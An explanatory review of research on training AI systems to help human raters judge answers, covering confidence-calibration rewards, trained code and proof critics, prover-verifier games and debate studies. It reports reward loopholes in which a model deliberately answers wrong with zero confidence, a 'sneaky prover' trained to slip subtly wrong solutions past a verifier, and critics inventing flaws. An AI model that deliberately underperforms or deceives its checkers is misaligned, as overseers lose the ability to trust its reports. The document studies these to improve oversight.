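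The speaker's confident answers also changed. After training, it answered a question about when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place with "December" at 100% confidence, and gave as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." It also added more detail to its answers, but the ranking does not depend on whether those details are true. A response that persuades the listener to accept a correct answer ranks joint best even if it does so with an invented detail. The ranking therefore rewards the speaker only for being honest about its confidence in the answer.

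### From trivia to common misconceptions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the Mistral speaker on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs. This is a more interesting test of transfer than more trivia would be, because the truth policy and the author policy give different answers when people are predictably wrong. Separate models judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative.

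| Speaker | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 99% |
| Trained to prefer correct answers | 39% | 97% |
| Trained with the listener | 55% | 90% |

The listener-trained speaker was truthful 28 percentage points more often than the original and informative 9 points less often. Some of the gain in truthfulness may come from replies such as "I don't know", which avoid a falsehood but tell the user nothing. Such replies can't explain the whole gain. Even if every uninformative reply counted as truthful, at least 45% of the listener-trained speaker's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with at most 27% of the original's. By the same calculation, its share of such answers was at least 6 points higher than that of the speaker trained only on correctness.

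This test had no listener, so it shows that the speaker's behaviour changed on unfamiliar questions, but not that anyone judged answers to them more accurately. The human test used only trivia. A listener who judges by tone also has no independent way to notice when a speaker sounds sure for no good reason. If the speaker misjudges its own accuracy on open questions, the listener will misjudge its answers too.

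### Forecasts from a paragraph

An accept-or-reject verdict is a crude measure of conveyed confidence. If the rater accepts anything that seems more likely than not, an assistant earns the same for conveying 51% as for conveying 99%. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used a finer reward. Their model, Llama 2 7B, received requests such as one for a paragraph on a famous adventure story whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board a ship. A reader of the paragraph then had to say how likely various answers were to the question of which book this is. Like the score that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, the reward is logarithmic:

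*r* = log *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer, *Treasure Island*. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 earns −0.105 and a forecast of 0.3 earns −1.204. The highest possible reward is 0, for complete certainty in the right answer.

This doesn't mean the model should always sound certain. Suppose only two answers, A and B, are possible and the reader believes whatever the paragraph conveys. The table gives the average reward for conveying a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance of A.

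| True chance of A | Reader gives A 0.9 | Reader gives A 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.33 | −1.12 |
| 30% | −1.64 | −0.61 |

Conveying the true chance gets the highest reward in both rows. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Knowing more also raises the reward, since an honest 90% gets a higher reward than an honest 30%. This standard of honesty is stricter than the one in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, under which an assistant could hide how sure it was. However, the "true chance" here is the chance that the stored answer is A, so predictable mistakes in the answer key distort this reward as well.

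The researchers trained Llama 2 in two steps. The first taught it to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs for each request and had a larger model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, then trained Llama 2 to write paragraphs like these. The second step was reinforcement learning with the log reward. Collecting human forecasts throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a simulated reader made of two models. One listed the answers a paragraph supported, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both had learned from a larger model's forecasts.

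All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The tests also included questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, science exam questions (SciQ), biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ) and a different task, writing short biographies of 500 people. For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another copy of the model to answer correctly, without asking it to express confidence.

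To measure calibration, they grouped forecasts by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. An error of 0.1 means that confidence differed from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness training | Accuracy, log reward | Calibration error, correctness training | Calibration error, first step only | Calibration error, log reward |
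|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

The calibration error fell on every test without any loss of accuracy. But any sensible expression of doubt would improve on the comparison model's calibration. That model's accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1 in every row, which means that readers took nearly everything it wrote as certain.

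The last two columns show the effect of the listener's forecasts. The log reward cut the remaining error by 35% on TriviaQA and by 32% on science questions, but by only about 12% on biomedical questions and biographies. Most of the improvement on these last two tests had already come from the first step, in which the model learned from summaries of its own samples and no reward depended on a reader. The benefit of the reward transfers, but it was smaller on the two tests that differed most from trivia.

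Calibration also got worse in absolute terms. On BioASQ, the trained model's answers were right 39% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.342. If the errors were all overconfidence, readers were about 73% sure on average. Someone who relied on these paragraphs in medicine would be badly misled about how much the model knew, though less so than if they relied on the comparison model's.

For the biographies, a larger model split each text into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to vaguer claims, which are more often correct. The trained model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and described his birthplace as uncertain, either Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so a reader would have ruled out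 the right answer despite the stated doubt.

People read the paragraphs only in the trivia test. The calibration error of their forecasts was 0.116 with the log-reward model and 0.404 with the comparison model, and their accuracy was about 60% with both. The simulated reader was therefore a good enough substitute for people on questions like those in training. The model often stated percentages, which probably helped because they are easy to read. Band and colleagues leave open how well models and people agree on what vaguer phrases mean.

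The reward also works only for questions with a short, definite answer, such as a title or a name. The paragraph can contain anything, but training rewards only its effect on the listener's forecast of that answer. Much of what a person would want to know about whether an AI system is safe to release, for example, can't be expressed as a single number.

### Stated confidence without a listener

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, left out the listener altogether. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Writing *c* = 1 if the answer matches the key and *c* = 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

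*r* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and an incorrect one −0.81. At a confidence of 0.3, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09. Ordinary training on correctness gives a reward of 1 or 0 regardless of confidence, so it never discourages a confident guess.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. They then tested it on the original version of HotpotQA and on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

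| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training on correctness made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on those questions, but the error was still seven times as large as on HotpotQA. RLCR also had a lower error than ordinary training when the researchers trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects (0.25 against 0.49), and when they used the newer Qwen3-8B (0.17 against 0.29).

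The averages hide large differences between the sets:

| Test set | RLCR accuracy | RLCR calibration error | Error after correctness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training did better only on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues attribute this to luck, since that model claimed 85–100% confidence on everything and the questions happened to be easy. The RLCR model must have been mostly underconfident on the easiest set, where it got 91% of answers right with an error of 0.30, and mostly overconfident on the hardest, where it got 12% right with an error of 0.34. If all the errors within each set were in the same direction, its average confidence was about 61% on the easy set and 46% on the hard one, so confidence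 differed by 15 points while accuracy differed by 79. The model seems to have carried over a level of confidence suited to moderately difficult questions and adjusted it too little.

It did better at ranking its own answers within a set. On CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, a randomly chosen correct answer had a 73% chance of receiving higher confidence than an incorrect one, compared with 50% after ordinary training. On GPQA, whose questions are most like those a non-expert would want help with, the figure was only 55%, hardly better than chance.

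If a model's confidence is uniformly too high or too low, a trainer with an answer key can correct it by measuring accuracy on a sample and rescaling. Nobody can do this for open questions, because nobody knows how often the model is right on them. But if the answers it is more confident in are still more likely to be right, a rater could use its confidence to decide which answers deserve more scrutiny.

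In one variant, Damani and colleagues gave a model some practice in analysing its uncertainty before training it with RLCR on mathematics. On other subjects, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer, a failure that had nothing to do with honesty. Its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, and adding an instruction not to enter numbers for questions unrelated to mathematics raised it to 49.8%. An answer key made the problem quick to spot, but a user who asked a long technical question and had no key might accept such an answer.

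The studies used different models, tests and measures of confidence, so their results do not show whether a listener is worth using. Stating confidence as a number is simpler and leaves less to interpretation. But a listener also responds to tone and irrelevant detail, which influence people even when a number is present.

Later work has mostly followed the simpler approach. *LoVeC* (2025) attaches a confidence score to statements in longer texts. The scores generalized to new datasets and to short answers, although the study covered only factual accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another method, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because improving one can interfere with the other.

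### Deliberately wrong answers

In all these experiments, the model chooses the answer it expresses confidence in, which creates a loophole. In the LACIE ranking, an incorrect answer that the listener rejects counts as much as a correct one that the listener accepts, so a speaker could score perfectly by giving only wrong answers that nobody would believe. The Mistral speaker did not do this. When it gave an answer, it was right about 60% of the time, much as before training. But when Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for calibration alone, its accuracy fell to zero, as it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which is perfect calibration for answers that are always wrong.

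Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out when a reward has this flaw. Suppose that the squared term in the RLCR formula counts *k* times. A model that has a chance *p* of being right and reports it honestly earns on average

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. With *k* = 1, as in RLCR, an honest attempt earns *p*², which is positive whenever *p* is above 0. With *k* = 2, it earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.3, an honest attempt earns 0.09 under the first rule and −0.12 under the second. So a trainer who puts more weight on calibration to get more honesty can end up rewarding the model for deliberately answering hard questions wrong.

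The experimental results matched the calculation. On a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs missing, a small Qwen model trained only on correctness got 21% of the hardest questions right. With *k* = 1 it got 20%, and with *k* = 2 it got 10%. Accuracy on the easiest questions fell proportionally much less, from 63% to 53%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy with *k* = 2 fell almost to zero. Some rewards therefore teach a model to stop trying on the kind of known-answer task that a trainer might choose to prepare it for open questions.

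An assistant that comments on somebody else's answer can't use this loophole, because it doesn't control whether the answer is right. The rater-accuracy reward defined earlier has this advantage because the candidate answer is fixed in advance. The advantage disappears if the same model also writes the candidate answers and learns from the assistant's reward.

### Questions that get their answers later

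The tests so far all used questions whose answers the researchers already had. Forecasting comes closer to open questions, because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains models on such outcomes, using several proper scoring rules as rewards. In theory, an honest probability earns the best expected score under all of these rules, but they penalise errors differently in different parts of the probability range.

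*AlphaBet* (2026) adds a step that looks more like assistance, in which one model gathers evidence about a coming event. The model reports probabilities on several dates before the outcome is known, and all of these forecasts are then scored against the outcome. The researchers also had models read evidence gathered by other models, to test whether training had improved the gathering of evidence or the reading of it, and found gains in both. Evidence that improves another model's forecast is more useful than a confident tone because the reader can examine it.

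Forecasting questions are still a special kind of open question. They have to be precise enough for an event to settle them, and the event has to come soon enough to be useful in training. A question like the one about the luminiferous aether, which took decades to settle, couldn't be used. Transfer within forecasting is also uncertain. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news articles. Researchers tested its calibration on unfamiliar questions, but not its performance in tournaments with expert forecasters or with real money at stake.

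## Experiments with trained critics and explainers

A rater can't tell from a confident tone alone whether the confidence is justified. A critic, an assistant that points out specific errors in an answer, gives the rater something to check, but it can also fail in a new way, by describing an error that isn't there. Most experiments with trained critics use computer code or mathematics, where software tests, stored answers or experts' marks provide an answer key.

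### Training a critic on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an early critic model from OpenAI, to review code that ChatGPT had written for users. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the code and comments on what is wrong with it. In one case, the user wanted a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name would also pass.

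Contractors created the answer key by planting bugs in ChatGPT's answers, the method Leike later described in his talk. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and aimed to keep only bugs it missed at least once. This made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained invented problems and nitpicks, then gave it an overall rating. A second model learned to predict the overall rankings, and its predictions set CriticGPT's reward.

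| | Rater-accuracy reward | CriticGPT's reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater knows | The answer and the assistance | Also the planted bug |
| What the rater decides | Whether the answer is right | Which critique is better |
| What sets the reward | Whether the verdict matches the key | A model's prediction of the ranking |

A contractor who knows about the bug will notice if a critique misses it. Knowing about the bug doesn't help the contractor check the critique's other claims, and contractors agreed less often about those. For these claims, CriticGPT's reward works much like an approval reward. The reward also doesn't measure whether the critique would have helped somebody who hadn't been told about the bug. Since most of the training code contained a planted bug, CriticGPT had little practice in confirming that code was correct.

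Training on planted bugs still helped. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse in automated evaluations, even on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers suspect that contractors disagreed too much about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

### Natural bugs and "flawless" answers

The researchers tested CriticGPT on natural bugs using answers that raters had scored low during ordinary rating work because they had found a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer.

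On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The model's advantage was smaller on natural bugs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the training transferred poorly, because those bugs were easier and the human critiques of them were more complete. People had already caught every natural bug in the set, so these results can't show how CriticGPT performs on errors that people miss.

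One clear sign of imperfect transfer was that, after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. A critic loses almost no reward for ignoring an error type that rarely appears in training. The researchers recovered much of the coverage by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing among them by reward model score plus a bonus for each passage a critique commented on. The 63% figure includes this step.

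McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

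These answers had no key, so the only evidence that an error was real was the opinion of someone who had just read an argument for it. Wen and colleagues showed that people under time pressure can be persuaded to make wrong judgments. Also, the 6% is for "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% is only for those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Part of the gap may therefore come from CriticGPT picking out worse answers, which is useful, and part from persuasion. Asking other contractors to rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques would help to separate the two effects.

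### Invented flaws

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a long list of complaints is more likely to include both. On one piece of encryption code, CriticGPT flagged a clash between two software libraries and a skipped authentication step. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of its comments on this code describes a bug that doesn't exist, but a reader who doesn't know the libraries would have trouble telling which.

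The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. Contractors often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own. The edited critiques missed fewer serious problems than critiques people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. However, they contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than critiques people wrote alone, so the contractors let some of CriticGPT's errors through. To filter out such errors, people must be able to check each claim, and they are less able to do that on the questions where they most need help.

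A perfect answer key doesn't prevent invented flaws if it covers only the verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find flaws in mathematical proofs and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the training proofs. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the model's, the reward is

*r* = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

A critic that gives a worthless proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if it made up the flaw it reports. The researchers therefore trained a second model on experts' ratings of critiques to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the reward by this model's rating. The table describes the case where the second model makes no mistakes.

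| Critique of a proof whose true score is 0 | Original reward | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the real flaw, scores it 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a flaw, scores it 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Finds no flaw, scores it 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the scores the critic gave to proofs did not become more accurate. Measuring only the accuracy of the scores would have missed the improvement. However, the ratings came from the same checking model that had helped set the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write what that model rates highly.

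Shao and colleagues also had to label new proofs that no expert had scored. They generated many independent critiques of each proof and had the model check every reported flaw several times. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score survived the checks, the proof received that score. If no valid flaw turned up, the proof was labelled correct. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, and they entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. The method relies on the fact that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. But a flawed proof is labelled correct if every critique misses its flaws, and nobody knows how often that happens on open questions.

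### Knowing the answer and convincing a judge

None of the CriticGPT results so far measure usefulness as defined earlier, the gain in the accuracy of a rater's verdicts. McAleese and colleagues tried to measure this on difficult competition programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated a great many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but they generated only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs.

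A critic that knows the answer may still fail to help the judge. In a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic model learned to classify solutions but was slow to learn to lead the judge to the right verdict. They ran the experiment because the critic's reward in their debates had stopped rising early, and they wanted to know whether the model could do better. A frozen copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kenton and colleagues caution that the rewards for classifying and for convincing aren't directly comparable, so the gap between the learning curves doesn't measure how much of the critic's knowledge failed to reach the judge.

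They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn, and a simple calculation shows why that would slow training. Suppose that the judge follows the critic with probability *c* and otherwise keeps its own verdict, which is right with probability *b*. If the critic is right with probability *p*, its average reward is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

The table uses invented numbers, with *b* = 0.7.

| How often the judge follows the critic | Reward if the critic is right 70% of the time | Reward if the critic is right 90% of the time |
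|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10% of the time | 0.70 | 0.72 |

With the stubborn judge, a large improvement in the critic's knowledge raises the reward by only 0.02. If the judge also gives different verdicts on the same material, which is the other proposed explanation, that variation can easily hide the increase.

The task may also be harder than ordinary criticism, because a critic rewarded for the judge's accuracy has to defend correct solutions as well, while a debate critic only has to attack. The judge was deciding whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. A judge who accepts that a step is wrong may have to solve the problem again. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the critiques from these runs in detail, so the cause is unknown.

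Work on programming shows the same separation more precisely. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to help a second model revise its programs. The critic first learned to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. It was then trained with a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows results on difficult competition problems, of which the second model solved 7.9% without any critique. The judging score combines how many passing and failing programs the critic identifies with how often it is right about them.

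| Critic | Judging score (out of 100) | Programs correct after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.2 | 8.4% |
| After imitation | 68.6 | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 11.8% |

Training the critic by imitation made it better at judging programs but no more helpful. Reinforcement learning then made it more helpful, though its judgment hardly changed. Part of the gain in helpfulness came from critiques that less often led the second model to break a correct program. This happened to 3.0% of all programs after imitation and 0.9% after reinforcement learning.

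Judging an answer and helping to improve it are skills that still depend on each other. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses separate rewards for judging an answer correctly and for helping another model improve it. Removing both the judging reward and a penalty that kept the critic close to its earlier behaviour lowered the critic's ability to judge and the accuracy of the revised answers. Training on judgment also made the critiques somewhat more helpful. Solving a problem is also a separate skill from judging someone else's solution. In *PhyCritic* (2026), training a model to solve problems about the physical world raised its score on such problems by 7.5 points but its score for judging answers by only 2.0.

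A model can also point out errors that it misses when giving a verdict. McAleese and colleagues trained models to classify code as altered or unaltered. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A trainer therefore can't use a classifier's accuracy as an upper limit on what a critic could show a rater.

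A critic rewarded for improving answers can earn that reward by doing the work itself. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a version of Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the critic and gave detailed advice to a coding agent on 50 tasks. On 23 of them, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code directly from the critic. This helps someone who only wants working code, but it is much less helpful to a rater, who now has to judge the critic's code as well.

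### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach trains the model that writes solutions to make them easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, while the sneaky prover had to convince it with solutions that had wrong answers.

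In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the stored answers and solutions from earlier provers. The prover then learned from a reward based on these scores. Let *v*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
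|---|---|---|
| More convincing than average, correct | *v*′ | −*v*′ |
| More convincing than average, wrong | −*v*′ | *v*′ |
| Average or less convincing | −1 | −1 |

Unlike the rater-accuracy reward, this one never rewards the helpful prover for leading the verifier to reject a wrong answer. It can even discourage honest doubt, because a prover with a wrong answer loses only 0.3 for a solution with *v*′ = 0.3 but loses 1 for a solution whose weaknesses are obvious. The researchers chose this version because training worked better with it than with one that put correctness first.

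The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The prover miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounds this up to 4 gallons and gets $100 per flatmate. The correct answer is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and each pays $75. The rest of the solution is reasonable, and someone reading quickly could easily miss the mistake.

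#### Time-limited human readers

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that were easier for the small verifier to judge were also easier for people. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time.

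By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as they judged solutions from the model before training, although the trained model solved many more problems. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to judge, as Leike described. The game therefore mainly kept solutions from becoming less clear as the model improved.

People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, but this result is less reliable. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. In the same pilot, people's accuracy did not change significantly from round to round when the prover was trained only to convince the verifier, which is a form of approval reward.

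Here, making answers clearer to one reader also made them clearer to another, on the same kind of problem. Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset and did not test other subjects. They expect that training on many subjects with known answers could carry over to subjects without them, but they have not shown this. School mathematics is a favourable case, because a person can check each step once it is written out clearly. They give face recognition as a contrasting example, since people do it easily but can't put their reasons into words.

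#### Separating solving from explaining

The game also made the model less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it. On their version of the school mathematics problems, the solver's answers were right 57.0% of the time and the translator's were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' was right 22.3% of the time.

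Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The method also keeps the solver's mistakes, because the translator has to give the same answer as the solver, and did so 99.8% of the time. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator presents these in a checkable form too. With the settings they used, the translator scores lower for an unconvincing version of a wrong answer than for a convincing one. Training does not reward it for warning the rater that the solver may be wrong.

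### Critics on unfamiliar tasks

The critic that Xie and colleagues trained learned only from programming problems and from revisions by a model like itself. They then paired it with a stronger model, GPT-4o, on two sets of programming problems:

| GPT-4o's programs that were correct | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 20.6% | 32.3% |
| Critique from the untrained critic | 20.2% | 35.4% |
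| Critique from the trained critic | 23.0% | 33.4% |

On CodeContests, the trained critic helped a model more capable than the one it had trained with, but on LiveCodeBench it helped less than the untrained critic did. The results were mixed even though the change of task and partner model was modest, since both benchmarks consist of programming problems with tests.

They also tested the critic on JudgeBench, where a model chooses the better of two GPT-4o answers. Its 350 pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics as well as code. The critic chose correctly 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its overall accuracy was similar to that of stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that some of its ability to judge code carries over to other subjects. However, no rater saw its critiques, so the test measures how accurately the critic judges answers,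 not how much it helps a rater.

Other studies reward a model directly for correct verdicts and then test its own answers on new subjects. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to mark mathematics solutions as right or wrong and then trained it to solve problems. It averaged 78.1% on five tests outside mathematics, including science, coding and general knowledge. A model trained for the same number of steps only on solving problems averaged 73.7%, slightly below the starting model's 74.5%.

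*Critique-Coder* (2025) reports a similar gain from adding practice at judging code to ordinary programming training. The model trained on both scored 4.0 points higher on logical reasoning tasks than one with ordinary training alone. Training only on critiques gave worse results than ordinary training, which *Critique-Coder* attributes to the mismatch between writing critiques and solving tasks. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for a model that checks coding agents' work. The model receives +1 if its verdict agrees with the software tests and −1 if it doesn't.

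Duo and colleagues also reward the written commentary that comes before each verdict, but the reward depends only on the verdict, not on whether anyone understands the commentary or finds it convincing. This training can therefore make a model better at science questions while its explanations stay unclear or include invented flaws, as they could in Shao and colleagues' original scheme.

The evidence on transfer to other subjects is therefore split. CriticGPT's review of "flawless" answers involved human raters and mostly unfamiliar tasks but had no answer key, while JudgeBench and the tests by Duo and colleagues had answer keys but no raters who used the critiques. A study could include both by training a critic on code and mathematics, then having non-experts judge answers to science questions with and without its help. Checking their verdicts against an answer key would show whether the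 critic made them more accurate, and experts could count how many of the reported flaws were real.

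## Experiments with hidden and visible evidence

A rater may need help because of an information gap, where the assistant has evidence the rater hasn't seen, or an ability gap, where the assistant reasons better about evidence they both have. Hidden-passage tasks create an information gap, which the assistant can often close by quoting the right sentence. A quotation won't help a rater judge a mathematical proof, because the rater can already see every line of it.

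Open questions can involve either gap. If an AI agent has left a log of a million actions, any evidence of harm may be in the log, where an assistant can point to it. But in 1870, no one could have settled whether the luminiferous aether existed by quoting a document. Researchers have mostly studied hidden passages, partly because they can make one of two equally capable people or models the expert just by withholding a text from the other.

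### Early studies without a benefit

The first debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers before a rater. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read each story and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short excerpts from the story.

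The 194 raters had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could look at the whole story, but its roughly 5,000 words were far too many to read in that time. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read everything. On these questions, raters were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% with the excerpts as well. Adding arguments to the excerpts did not improve accuracy, which was 72%.

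One possible reason was that neither writer could respond to the other. Later in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 raters, the best half of a pilot group, five minutes per judgment. With excerpts alone, the raters chose correctly 75% of the time, chose wrongly 18% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, these figures were 72% and 21%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

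One of their questions shows why excerpts may not be enough. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has captured a group of people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same passage, where the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that. The rater has to trust the writer who points it out, search the story, or notice that the other writer has no better quotation.

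### Later studies with a benefit

Three later studies found that debate could help. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and also tried GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. All three compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time.

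| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned | – | 68% | 77% |

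These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the later researchers changed both the task and the comparison. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a rater who already has both sides' excerpts. In the later studies, raters could see the story only through the debaters' quotations, and the researchers tested whether two advisers are better than one who may be hiding the decisive evidence.

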